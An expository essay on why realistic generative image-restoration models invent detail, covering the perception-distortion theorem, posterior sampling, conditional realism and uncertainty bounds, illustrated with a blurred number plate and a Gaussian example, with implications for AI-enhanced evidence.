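# Must realistic generative models fabricate detail, and what follows for AI-produced evidence

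## Source, record and output: what counts as invented detail

Generative models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from a large collection of photographs, scans, recordings or texts, and then produce new items of the same kind. They are often used to repair incomplete or degraded data. A model might complete a hospital scan from only some of the measurements a full picture would need, sharpen a distant face in a phone photo, or turn an hour of patchy audio into a clean page of minutes. In each case some information was lost, but the finished product looks complete. Researchers call the false material that enters this way *hallucination*. Whether realistic models can avoid it, and how far anyone should rely on their output, depends on a few distinctions that the word "enhancement" blurs.

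### From source to output

The *source*, X, is the actual scene, body or conversation. The *record*, Y, is what a camera, scanner or note-taker kept of it. The *output*, X̂, is what the model makes from the record. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) assigns probabilities to each step. Some sources are more common than others, a given source can lead to different records, and the system may add some randomness of its own when it turns a record into an output. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) explicitly makes an assumption that matters later, that once the record is fixed, the output has no further connection to the source. Whatever the model adds to the record comes from what it learned in training about how such things usually look.

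A record is *lossy* if no method could recover the source from it with certainty. Blur loses information by averaging. Two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 200 average to 150, and so do two pixels that were both 150. Noise adds a random amount to each reading, so a 150 may have been a 147. Cropping discards whatever lay outside the frame, and compression rounds values off to save space, so several different originals end up as the same file. Forgetting has much the same effect. A witness who remembers "a dark car" has a record that fits a black car, a navy one and a bottle-green one.

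A source can be impossible to recover even when a fixed rule, with no randomness, produces the record. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2023) lists colourising, filling holes in a picture, enlarging small images and cleaning up JPEG files as examples. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) cites work by Bhadra and colleagues that traces false structures in scans to parts of the object that contributed nothing to the data and to parts that no method can restore stably. The second kind of loss is less obvious, because those parts did affect the data, but so faintly that a tiny measurement error would change the result.

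A lossy record could have come from any of a set of realistic sources, given the known level of noise. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls this set the feasible set. The distance between its two most different members is a natural measure of how much the record leaves undetermined about its source.

### A plate with one doubtful character

Number plates make a good test case because the right answer is short and usually known to somebody. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on 3,000 vehicles filmed in Curitiba, Brazil, in conditions that included rain and darkness. Each team got five distant frames per vehicle and had to read all seven characters correctly. The winners did so for 82.13% of the plates, and the mean across all teams was 61.3%.

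Among the pairs that enhancement software confuses, Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution*, name 8 and B. *Efficient License Plate Recognition via Pseudo-Labeled Supervision with Grounding DINO and YOLOv8* (2025) puts that confusion down to the similar rounded strokes of the two characters and the small spaces these enclose. In Brazil the layout of the plate often settles the matter. Older plates there have three letters followed by four digits, so the position alone rules one reading out. The example that follows needs a plate scheme without that help, where either character may stand in the doubtful place. It has two assumptions:

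1. The source X is an 8 or a B, each with probability 0.5.
2. The record Y is a smear that looks a little more like an 8 or a little more like a B. Whichever character is really there, the smear leans towards it with probability 0.6 and towards the other with probability 0.4.

Of a thousand such cars, 500 would carry an 8 and 500 a B. The smear would lean to 8 for 300 of the cars with an 8 and 200 of those with a B, so 300 of the 500 smears that lean to 8 would come from a real 8. An investigator who has one of these smears and no other clue should put the probability of an 8 at 0.6. The record sets that probability, and better software cannot raise it because the smear contains no further information about the character.

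Suppose the smear is 60% likely to be an 8 and 40% likely to be a B, and somebody asks for a clean picture. A system could print the *average estimate*, the mean of the possible sources weighted by their probability, which here is a grey image of an 8 at 60% strength laid over a B at 40%. It could print the *best guess*, the single most probable source, which is a crisp 8 every time. Or it could use *posterior sampling*, which draws one candidate at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, that gives a crisp 8 six times in ten and a crisp B the other four.

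The average estimate and the best guess also behave differently on whole pictures. Blau and Michaeli added noise to grids of 100 small squares, about one in eleven of them blank and the rest containing a handwritten digit. The average estimates came out blurry. The best guesses were sharp, but more and more of them were blank squares as the noise grew. This happened because no two handwritten digits are quite alike, so any particular image of a digit is less probable than a blank, which is always the same.

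### Fidelity, consistency and realism

*Fidelity* is how close the output is to the source. Its opposite is *distortion*, which engineers often measure as mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Measuring either requires the source, which a real user does not have.

*Consistency* means that the output agrees with the record. A user can check this by blurring or shrinking the output in the way the camera did and comparing the result with the record. The two should match exactly if there was no noise, and to within the noise otherwise. An output that fails this check cannot be the source, but the check cannot distinguish among the candidates that pass. On the doubtful plate, it may well rule out a K, but an 8 and a B could both have produced the smear.

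*Realism*, which the imaging literature also calls perceptual quality, refers to whether outputs look like the real thing. It can be judged without the source or the record. The word covers two different requirements.

Realism can mean that a single output looks plausible. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) treats an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a stated population, so the standard for a chest scan differs from that for a holiday photograph. A plausible sample need not be the most probable one. Theis gives the example of a coin very slightly biased towards heads. The most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault.

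The other demand is that the outputs, taken together, should match real sources. A system that always printed the same excellent photograph would satisfy the first demand, but Theis points out that people who saw many of its outputs would soon notice the repetition. Ohayon and colleagues use two measures to distinguish the demands. *Precision* is the probability that a random output could occur among real sources. *Recall* is the probability that the system could produce a random real source. A plate reader that prints 8 for every smear has perfect precision but a recall of one half, because it never prints B.

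Ohayon and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they add that outputs match reality if and only if both measures are perfect. Under their definitions as worded, a reader that printed 8 for 99 smears in a hundred and B for the last would score perfectly on both, since each character can occur, but its frequencies would be badly off. From here on, *realism* without qualification means a full match, including frequencies.

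There is a neat way to put a number on it. Show an examiner one image, chosen by a fair coin to be either a real source or an output, and ask which it is. Blau and Michaeli use a standard result for the best success rate that any examiner could reach:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here $p_X$ and $p_{\hat X}$ are the distributions of real sources and of outputs, and $d_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance* between them. For a finite list of possibilities, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each item. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical and the examiner can do no better than toss a coin, to 1, when they don't overlap and the examiner is never wrong. For the reader that always prints 8, the probability of each character differs from the real one by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 and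 the examiner's best success rate is 75%.

The formula assumes an ideal examiner who knows both distributions perfectly. Real people do worse, so the distance may be greater than zero even if a panel of volunteers cannot tell outputs from photographs. A perfect score also doesn't show that the outputs are faithful to the record. Blau and Michaeli note that a system could achieve one by ignoring the record and outputting random natural images.

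To address that last loophole, a stricter test also shows the examiner the record. Cohen and colleagues define realism this way. The test requires *conditional realism*, meaning that for each record, the outputs should occur with the same frequencies as the real sources that could have produced that record. The formula stays the same, except that it now compares pairs of record and image.

| System | Prints, when the smear leans to 8 | Best examiner, image only | Best examiner, image and record |
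|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | A blend of 8 and B | 100% | 100% |
| Best guess | Always 8 | 50% | 70% |
| Posterior sampling | 8 in 60% of runs, B in 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss that ignores the smear | 8 or B, half each | 50% | 55% |

No real plate carries a blend, so an examiner can spot the average estimate at once. The best guess passes the looser test because half of all smears lean each way, so its output is half 8s and half Bs, like the real plates. It passes by luck, and it failed badly in the experiment with the blank squares. An examiner who also has the record can detect the best guess, because its character always agrees with the lean of the smear, whereas on real plates the two disagree four times in ten. Only posterior sampling passes both tests. The coin toss ignores the smear, which is the only clue, yet it comes closer to passing the stricter test than the best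 guess does. This is a first sign that realism can reduce accuracy.

### Invented detail

Content in an output is *invented detail* if it is specific, the record does not determine it, and it is presented as if the record did, with no warning to the viewer.

*Super-Resolution of License Plate Images Using Attention Modules and Sub-Pixel Convolution Layers* (Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of invented detail. When a character was ambiguous, the model tended to draw whichever one best fitted the degraded input, with clean edges and in the correct font. A 3 came out as a J on one plate, and a Z as a 2 on another. Nothing in the image marked those characters as less certain than the ones around them.

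Most technical definitions are narrower, because they compare the output with the truth. Cohen and colleagues count realistic-looking details that are absent from the true image, and Iagaru and colleagues likewise require the detail to be both realistic and false. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, count meaningful content that is unfaithful to the source and that the procedure introduced or strongly amplified. They distinguish visible glitches, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone, from plausible details, which a viewer can detect only by comparing the output with the source.

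Under the definition used here, a guessed detail is invented even if it happens to be right. If a smear has a 60% chance of being an 8 and a system prints it as a crisp 8, truth-based definitions call the result a hallucination only in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. Those definitions make sense for a researcher who has the original on file, since they count actual errors. A detective has only the smear and the printout, and a correct 8 looks the same as a wrong one and comes from the same process and the same evidence. Calling only the correct one sound would imply that it was based on information the system did not have.

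This choice leaves the boundary vague. Hardly any record determines anything with probability exactly 1, and it would be unreasonable to call a character invented when the odds are a million to one in its favour. "Determine" has to mean something like "settle well enough for the purpose", and a parking operator can accept more doubt than a criminal court. The truth-based definitions have the same problem. Iagaru and colleagues concede that hallucination is a fuzzy concept and that no single threshold separates correct from incorrect details, so they leave it to experts to set sensible ranges for each application.

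A smooth blur fails the first condition because it shows nothing specific. Jin and colleagues also do not count blur or missing texture in itself as hallucination. Blur can still do harm if it removes a small tumour and a doctor reads the smooth patch as healthy tissue. The sharp blank squares in the digit experiment do meet the condition, because they show a definite absence of a digit. Where the noise had left open whether a digit was there, that absence was invented.

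Whether a colourised photograph contains invented detail can depend on its caption. Grey tones do not determine whether a dress was red or green, so a red dress is specific and undetermined. If viewers know from the caption that the colours are a suggestion, the third condition is not met and the red is not invented detail. It becomes invented detail if someone crops out the caption and passes the file on.

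A deliberate deepfake, such as a video of a minister giving a speech she never gave, meets all three conditions. It is an odd case because there was no speech, and so no source. There is nothing to compare the video with for fidelity or consistency, so only realism still applies. The definition does not mention intent, so it covers both the forger and the honest technician who presses "enhance". That seems right for someone who has only the file. The technician's case is harder to guard against because nobody involved is lying.

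A police sketch artist also works from a lossy record, a witness's memory, and fills in the gaps. The artist draws ears even if the witness never noticed them. The pencil style is mostly what prevents the sketch from misleading viewers. They know that such a drawing is a likeness based on a description, so they don't rely on details like the shape of the earlobes. If the artist produced the same face as a sharp colour photograph, with pores and stray hairs, it would be based on exactly the same information from the witness, but viewers would lose their one cue to how limited that information was.

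## Why realism costs accuracy: the perception-distortion theorem

Before 2017, image researchers knew that the enhancement programs whose pictures looked best often scored worse on accuracy than programs with duller output. Most blamed the accuracy measures. Squared error matches human judgements of similarity rather badly, so researchers kept looking for a better measure that would remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli proved that, in general, no measure can, because part of the conflict comes from the information lost when the image was degraded.

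### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a customer will accept an average distortion of up to D. The best realism that any system could then offer is

$$P(D) = \min_{\bar\Delta \le D} d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Δ is any measure of the difference between source and output that is zero when they are equal, and $\bar\Delta$ is its average over all sources and records. The distance d between the two distributions can be total variation or one of many other measures. The minimum is taken over every possible way of turning records into outputs within the limit D, including ones that nobody has built. P(D) can be read as a *realism gap*. It is zero when the outputs have exactly the same distribution as real sources, and larger values mean less realistic outputs.

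Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows and that it is convex, meaning that its graph never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. The convexity result requires d to be convex in the distribution of outputs, as total variation and most other common distances are. Both results hold for any Δ.

The result depends on the set-up. The record must be lossy, because otherwise a system could return the source itself, with no distortion and no gap. The output must depend on the source only through the record. An investigator who finds a second photograph of the car has a better record, and so a lower curve. Realism here is a property of a system's outputs as a whole.

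P(D) never rises as D increases, because a higher D allows more systems and excludes none, so the best one cannot get worse. To prove convexity, we take the best system at distortion D₁ and the best at D₂, and build a new one that tosses a fair coin for each record to choose between them. Its average distortion is at most halfway between D₁ and D₂. Its outputs are an even mixture of theirs, and because d is convex, the gap of the mixture is at most the average of their two gaps. The best system at the halfway distortion does at least as well as this one. A biased coin extends the argument to the other points between D₁ and D₂.

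That the curve never rises is almost a truism, because any system that meets a strict limit on error also meets a looser one. A level curve would also never rise, and on a level curve extra accuracy would not reduce realism. Convexity rules out a level stretch before the curve reaches zero. A convex curve that has stopped falling cannot start to fall again, and this one has to reach zero somewhere, since a system that prints random real photographs has no realism gap.

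$D_{\min}$ is the least possible average distortion, and $D_{\max}$ is the least average distortion at which perfect realism is possible. Between those two values, a system on the curve can gain accuracy only by losing realism. This tradeoff disappears only when $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are equal, which happens in some special cases.

### Why the smallest error rarely looks real

In a small example from Blau and Michaeli, the source is −1, 0 or 1, and the record adds bell-shaped noise with variance 1. If 0 has probability 0.2 and the other two values have probability 0.4 each, then for a reading of exactly 1, the average of the three values, weighted by their probabilities given that reading, is about 0.60, which is not a possible source value. Across all readings, these averages cover the whole range between −1 and 1, and practically none equals −1, 0 or 1.

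The best guess also fails to match the distribution of the sources, even though it does no averaging. It always picks a value the source can take, and it makes the fewest errors. But with these probabilities it outputs 1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one, so it never outputs 0, although a fifth of all sources are 0. The same thing happens whenever each outer value is more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, because an outer value is then more likely than 0 for every reading.

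Without the 0, the source is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the best guess also takes each value half the time. If distortion is measured by counting wrong answers, the most accurate system is therefore also perfectly realistic, and $D_{\min}$ equals $D_{\max}$. By this measure, the same is true of the number plate with one doubtful character. The best guess is wrong for 40% of cars, which no system can improve on, and it already matches the frequencies of real plates.

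This match is lucky and easily broken. Suppose that 55% of the plates carry an 8. Following the lean is still the best guess, but it now prints an 8 for 51% of cars (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4) instead of 55%. Blau and Michaeli proved a general version of this. If the record is lossy and a single system minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can spoil the match, because that system handles each record separately and cannot adjust to how often each one comes up. If several systems tie for the least distortion, at least one of them is unrealistic. Training a model purely for accuracy may also produce realism, but no accuracy measure guarantees it.

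In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) extended the theorem to a third quantity, the error rate of a program that classifies the restored picture, and mentioned blurred number plates as a use. They concluded that distortion, realism gap and classification errors cannot all be minimal at once. As with the original theorem, they proved only that a function never rises, in this case the lowest achievable error rate as the limits on distortion and realism gap are loosened. If distortion counts wrong characters, the plate with equal odds is a counterexample to their conclusion, because the best guess minimises all three. Their more useful finding for reading plates is that no processing of a record can lower the error rate of the best possible reader. Where the cause of the blur is known, they recommend classifying the blurred image directly, without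 restoring it.

### Perfect realism costs at most double

For squared error, the loss of accuracy that realism requires is bounded. Blau and Michaeli used posterior sampling to prove that $D_{\max}$ is at most twice $D_{\min}$.

Fix one record. The sources compatible with it have some mean m and some variance v (for a picture, add up the variances of the pixels). The average estimate is m, so its expected squared error is v. Posterior sampling draws $\hat X$ from the same candidates with the same probabilities, independently of which one is the true source X. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value, its squared error is

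$$\mathbb{E}[(X-\hat X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(X-m)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat X-m)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(X-m)(\hat X-m)] = v + v - 0$$

The last term vanishes because the output is independent of the source once the record is fixed. Averaged over all records, v becomes $D_{\min}$, so posterior sampling has an error of $2D_{\min}$. It is also perfectly realistic, because picking a record at random and then sampling a source from the posterior for that record reproduces the frequencies of real sources. Perfect realism is therefore achievable with an error of $2D_{\min}$, and possibly less.

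Realism can at most double the error, from $D_{\min}$ to $2D_{\min}$. If the record nearly determines what the source was, $D_{\min}$ is close to zero, so realism adds very little error.

To put numbers on the plate, score an 8 as 1 and a B as 0, so that printing the wrong crisp character has a squared error of 1. For a smear that leans to 8, the average estimate is 0.6. It is off by 0.4 in 60% of cases and by 0.6 in the other 40%, which gives a squared error of 0.24. Posterior sampling is wrong whenever the draw and the truth differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, exactly double. The best guess is wrong in 40% of cases, so its squared error is 0.40. It is just as realistic overall as posterior sampling, and it costs less. (Only the stricter demand of conditional realism forces the full 0.48.)

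### The exact shape of the trade-off

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error. They measured the realism gap by the *Wasserstein-2 distance*. To find it, pair up real sources and outputs so that the average squared difference between partners is as small as possible, and take the square root of that average. They also turned the question round and asked for the least distortion D(P) that a system can have if its gap is at most P. For any distribution of sources and any kind of damage, the answer is

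$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le P \le P^*$$

where $D^*$ is the squared error of the average estimate (the same number as $D_{\min}$) and $P^*$ is the average estimate's own realism gap. For gaps larger than $P^*$ the curve stays level at $D^*$, since the average estimate already qualifies. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) derives a similar pattern for compression, with a stretch where the demand for realism costs nothing and a squared penalty beyond it.

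The formula follows from geometry. The squared error of any output equals $D^*$ plus the mean squared difference between that output and the average estimate, for the same reason that the cross term vanished above. The best system therefore stays as close as possible to the average estimate while getting within $P$ of the distribution of real sources. The average estimates are $P^*$ from that distribution. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, like distances on a map, so any system within $P$ of the real distribution must be at least $P^* - P$ from the average estimate, and squaring that distance gives the penalty.

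The shortest route is a straight line, which is why blending works. Let $X^*$ be the average estimate and $\hat X_0$ the cheapest perfectly realistic output. Freirich and colleagues proved that the weighted average

$$\hat X_P = \left(1 - \tfrac{P}{P^*}\right)\hat X_0 + \tfrac{P}{P^*}\,X^*$$

has a gap of exactly P and the least distortion possible at that gap. Nobody has to train a new system for each point on the curve. Two are enough, one at either end.

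On the plate, the average estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, each for half of the smears. The smallest change that turns them into real characters moves 0.6 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0, so $P^*$ is 0.4. The squared error at perfect realism is then 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, which confirms that the best guess has the lowest error of any perfectly realistic system. An equal blend of the best guess and the average estimate outputs 0.8 or 0.2. Its gap is 0.2 and its squared error is 0.28. Closing the first half of the gap therefore adds 0.04 to the squared error, and closing the second half adds 0.12. Those proportions are the same in every problem, because the added error grows with the square of the amount of the gap closed, so each equal step toward realism adds more error than the one before.

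For a second example, suppose the source is a single number drawn from a bell curve (a *Gaussian* distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the record adds independent noise with the same variance. The average estimate is half the reading, and its mean squared error is 0.50. Given the reading, the possible sources also follow a bell curve, which peaks at its mean, so the best guess is the same number. These outputs vary too little, with a variance of 0.5 where real sources have 1, which would show up in a picture as low contrast.

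The fix that adds the least error is to shrink the readings less. Multiplying each one by $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, gives outputs with a variance of exactly 1, so they are perfectly realistic. A formula from Blau and Michaeli gives the squared error here as $1 + 2a^2 - 2a$ when each reading is multiplied by $a$. For $a = 1/\sqrt2$, that is $2 - \sqrt2$, or 0.586. Perfect realism therefore adds 17% to the minimum error and requires no randomness.

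| Squared error | Number plate | Gaussian with equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Cheapest perfectly realistic output | 0.40 (best guess) | 0.586 (rescaled reading) |
| Posterior sampling | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Random real source, record ignored | 0.50 | 2.00 |

So the error added by perfect realism can be far below the ceiling, though it grows as the record gets worse. If the noise has nine times the variance of the source, the least possible error is 0.90, and the least error with perfect realism is 1.37, which is 52% more. The ratio of the two errors approaches two only as the record becomes worthless. Freirich and colleagues found that posterior sampling has the least error of any perfectly realistic method when the record preserves some components of the source perfectly and carries no information about the others. They think this is rare in practice, so a designer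 who uses posterior sampling only to get realistic outputs is usually accepting more error than necessary.

A fourfold enlargement has to produce sixteen pixels from each pixel of the record, and no fixed rescaling can supply that much independent variation. In the Gaussian case, Freirich and colleagues have to add random noise to the output when the record contains fewer numbers than the source.

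### Whose realism, and over how many images

Nobody has settled which distance between distributions best matches what people perceive as realistic. Blau and Michaeli acknowledge this, and Theis notes that no formal notion of realism has wide acceptance. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) adds that researchers adopted such distances as a modelling assumption rather than deriving them from first principles.

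The theorem holds up fairly well against this objection because it covers nearly any distance. The extra error required for perfect realism doesn't depend on which distance is chosen, provided that the distance is zero only when the distributions match. Between lowest error and perfect realism, however, the choice can change which of two readers counts as more realistic. For example, two plate readers could both have a squared error of 0.28. One prints the equal blend from above, a strong 8 with a faint B over it or the reverse. The other prints the best guess for a quarter of the smears, chosen at random, and the grey average for the rest. By Wasserstein distance, the blend is closer to real plates (0.20 against 0.35). By total variation it is further away, because an ideal examiner could always tell the blends from real plates but would be right only 87.5% of the time with the other reader's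 output. It would take an experiment to find out which reader's output people find more realistic.

People may also not require an exact match. Theis points out that a distance of zero means even an observer who has seen an endless stream of outputs couldn't tell them from real ones. Real viewers see only one or a few, so they might accept a system that gives up less accuracy. In the Gaussian example, an ideal examiner shown one number, either an average estimate or a real source, would identify it correctly only 58% of the time, so the most accurate output nearly passes for real without any change. In the plate example, a more forgiving viewer doesn't help, because an output must be crisp to pass for a real character even once, and no crisp output has an expected squared error below 0.40.

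A related limit is that the theorem treats both distortion and realism as averages over cases. In 60% of cases the best guess at the plate is sharp and exactly right, which is consistent with the theorem, so the theorem cannot show that a particular sharp image is wrong. Apart from the lucky exceptions, it rules out a system that is both as accurate as possible and perfectly realistic over the full set of cases.

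### The trade-off in practice

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for *super-resolution*, the enlargement of small images. The programs enlarged images four times, and the test images came from BSD100, a standard set of 100 photographs. Blau and Michaeli measured distortion in six ways, from plain pixel error to a comparison of the features that a neural network extracts. They measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score that compares an image's statistics with those of natural photographs and does not need the original. On all six distortion measures, no program combined low distortion with high realism. Among the programs that came closest, the more realistic ones were less accurate. The pattern held for three other automatic realism scores and for colour images, though the trade-off was milder for distortion measures that capture the content of a picture.

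The theorem predicts the empty corner, but the corner could also be empty because nobody had yet written a better program than the sixteen tested. Without the true distribution of photographs, nobody can say exactly where the forbidden region begins. The automatic scores are also imperfect. One program left a crosshatch pattern in its images, and the scores differed on how bad that was. The program's NIQE score was so poor that it fell outside the plots.

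The experiment with handwritten digits and blank squares is firmer evidence, because the researchers knew the distribution and could calculate the average estimate exactly. They trained a series of denoising networks to reduce squared error plus a penalty for unrealistic outputs. A second network supplied the penalty by learning to distinguish the outputs from real digits, an arrangement called a *generative adversarial network*. As the researchers raised the weight on the penalty from 0 to 0.3, the outputs went steadily from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. The most accurate network came very close to the calculated optimum. A network with an intermediate weight had the same squared error as the best guess and was far more realistic.

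Freirich and colleagues tested their blending result on the same 100 photographs, with 12 programs. They averaged the outputs of EDSR, the program with the lowest error, and ESRGAN, a highly realistic one, pixel by pixel with various weights. The blends came closer to the estimated curve than the existing programs did. A blend with 12% EDSR had a smaller realism gap than a version of SRGAN, an earlier realistic program, and practically the same error (a root mean squared error of 18.15 against 18.09). The position of the curve is approximate, because the calculation treats EDSR's output as the true average estimate and compares only the means and covariances of small patches.

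The split between accuracy and realism was still present in 2026. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 31 teams enlarged 100 photographs fourfold. One track ranked the teams by accuracy and the other by a perceptual score. The teams placed second to ninth on the perceptual track were the bottom eight on the accuracy track. SamsungAICamera won both tracks, which is consistent with the theorem because a strong system can beat weaker ones on both measures without any of them crossing the curve. The perceptual score also does not measure realism alone, because two of its components compare the output with the original.

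The mathematics can explain only part of the lost accuracy. The contest measured accuracy in decibels, where a loss of 3 means roughly double the squared error. The runner-up on the perceptual track scored 25.61 and the runner-up on the accuracy track scored 33.45, so the perceptual system had about six times the squared error. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the least possible squared error. Most of the loss must therefore come from the systems, and better ones could recover it.

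Several recent methods let a user move along the curve with a single trained model. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) built one controlled by a single dial. At one end it returns the average estimate, and at the other it carries the damaged image to the distribution of real ones. They proved that the dial follows the optimal curve exactly for Gaussian sources whose components all have the same variance. On photographs of faces it gave smooth curves, and the range of the dial widened as the noise increased, as the formula predicts when $P^*$ grows. But when the task was to fill in one large missing box, the steady trade-off between accuracy and realism broke down near the realistic end. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) describes an adjustable model for compression and mentions a cruder control for restoration, averaging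 several posterior samples. In the plate example, averaging two samples gives a squared error of 0.36, halfway between posterior sampling and the average estimate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, first approximate the best guess, then add noise to it and sample from there. Adding more noise should make the result more realistic and less accurate. On four restoration tasks with face photographs, their method gave a better trade-off than the earlier adjustable methods they tested. But on some tasks where the record had only light noise, adding more noise during restoration reduced both accuracy and realism. For photographs with half of the pixels missing, accuracy fell from 28.1 to 27.2 decibels, while a standard measure of the realism gap rose from 61 to 92. Zhang and colleagues explain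 that light noise in the record leaves fewer plausible sources, which brings accuracy and realism into closer agreement. The factor-of-two ceiling leads to the same expectation, because where the least possible error is small, there is little accuracy to trade for realism, and flaws in the sampler can easily outweigh the gain.

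## Why a realistic output has to commit to guesses

Squared error adds up every difference between output and source, whatever its kind. Faint grain across a whole photograph can contribute as much as one wrong character on a number plate, though only the wrong character would mislead an investigator. The trade-off between realism and squared error therefore doesn't show whether realistic systems must invent content or just err slightly more everywhere. Cohen and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring how unpredictable the error is, not how large.

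### How much the record leaves open

Their measure starts from *entropy*, which describes how widely the possibilities spread. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in a region, its entropy h is the logarithm of the region's volume. *Entropy power* turns this into the units of a variance. For a source made of d numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, it is

$$N(X) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(X)/d}$$

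The entropy power of X is the variance, in each direction, of the round bell curve that has the same entropy as X. A number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 has an entropy power of 0.059. Its variance is higher, at 0.083, because a bell curve has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

The *inherent uncertainty*, N(X|Y), is the entropy power of the source given the record. It depends on what the record lost, and no software can reduce it. In the Gaussian example where source and noise both have variance 1, the possible source values for a given reading follow a bell curve with variance 0.5, so the inherent uncertainty is also 0.5.

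Cohen and colleagues looked for the least entropy power that the error, $\hat X - X$, can have at a given level of conditional realism. They measured the realism gap P by the overlap, for each record, between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of possible sources. (Formally it is a Rényi divergence of order ½, which is minus twice the logarithm of the overlap, averaged over records.) It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when they do not overlap at all. Their lower bound is

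$$N(\hat X - X \mid Y) \;\ge\; \eta(P)\, N(X\mid Y), \qquad \eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d}-1\right)^2 - 1}$$

At perfect conditional realism, the gap P is 0 and the multiplier η is 2, so the uncertainty of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. As P grows, η falls towards 1, so this minimum falls towards the inherent uncertainty itself.

The doubling follows from the *entropy power inequality*, a standard result by which the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. The output and the source are independent given the record. Under perfect conditional realism they also have the same distribution for every record, so each contributes N(X|Y) and the sum is 2N(X|Y). For bell curves with the same shape, the inequality is an equality and the uncertainty exactly doubles.

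The number of dimensions, d, affects η only through P/d, the gap per dimension. With a total gap of 1, η is 1.04 for a single number, 1.75 for 100 numbers and 1.97 for 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off gets harsher in high dimensions, where a small gain in realism can bring a large rise in uncertainty. Part of this comes from measuring the gap as a total. This kind of gap adds up over independent pixels, so a total of 1 is a very strict requirement for a picture with 10,000 of them. If the gap per pixel stays the same, η does not change with the size of the picture.

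The formula also fails as a general lower bound between its endpoints. Suppose that, given the record, the source follows a bell curve with variance 1 in each of 1,000 independent directions, so that the inherent uncertainty is 1. For each record, a system tosses a fair coin. On heads it draws a posterior sample, and on tails it returns the average estimate with a little noise. Its overlap with the possible sources is at least $\sqrt{1/2}$, so its gap is at most 0.69, for which the formula gives η = 1.93. But the entropy of a mixture is at most the average of the two entropies plus that of the coin, which limits the entropy power of the error to about 1.42, below the formula's bound. The proof replaces the output with a bell curve of the same entropy and wrongly assumes that the replacement meets the same limit on the gap. The formula does hold when outputs and possible sources both follow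 bell curves, and the factor of two at perfect realism does not depend on that assumption.

### Why the cost is now exactly double

Perfect overall realism at most doubles the squared error, and often raises it by much less. Perfect conditional realism always doubles the error because it leaves the designer less choice.

In the Gaussian example, multiplying every reading by 0.71 gives outputs with the right overall spread, at a squared error of 0.586. But that system always returns 0.71 for a reading of exactly 1, while the real sources behind that reading vary, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. An examiner who can see the reading will soon notice that the output is always the same. To pass, the system has to draw its output from a distribution with that mean and variance, without any information about which source was the true one. No other distribution would pass, so any system that passes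 has a squared error of 1.00, twice the minimum.

*Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) proves that perfect conditional realism implies perfect overall realism, so conditional realism is never easier to achieve. The two can be equally hard to achieve in compression, where the designer also decides what to keep in the record. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) gives an example in which distortion is measured by squared error, realism is measured by squared Wasserstein-2 distance, and the sender and receiver share no random numbers.

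### Is an unpredictable error a hallucination?

Cohen and colleagues tested super-resolution programs by enlarging the BSD100 photographs fourfold. The programs ranged from EDSR, trained for accuracy, to ESRGAN and several diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The researchers measured realism with three automatic metrics. No program combined high realism with low uncertainty, and among those that came closest, modest gains in realism went with steep rises in uncertainty. Uncertainty also rose with distortion. A second experiment, in which diffusion models filled in missing parts of pictures, showed the same trends.

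These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of whole photographs, so Cohen and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the uncertainty, computed from the covariance of the errors. That bound can rise while the uncertainty itself stays the same. However, when they repeated the super-resolution test with direct entropy estimates on 9-by-9-pixel patches, the trends were similar. The automatic raters also score each picture without using the record, so they do not measure the conditional realism the theorem concerns.

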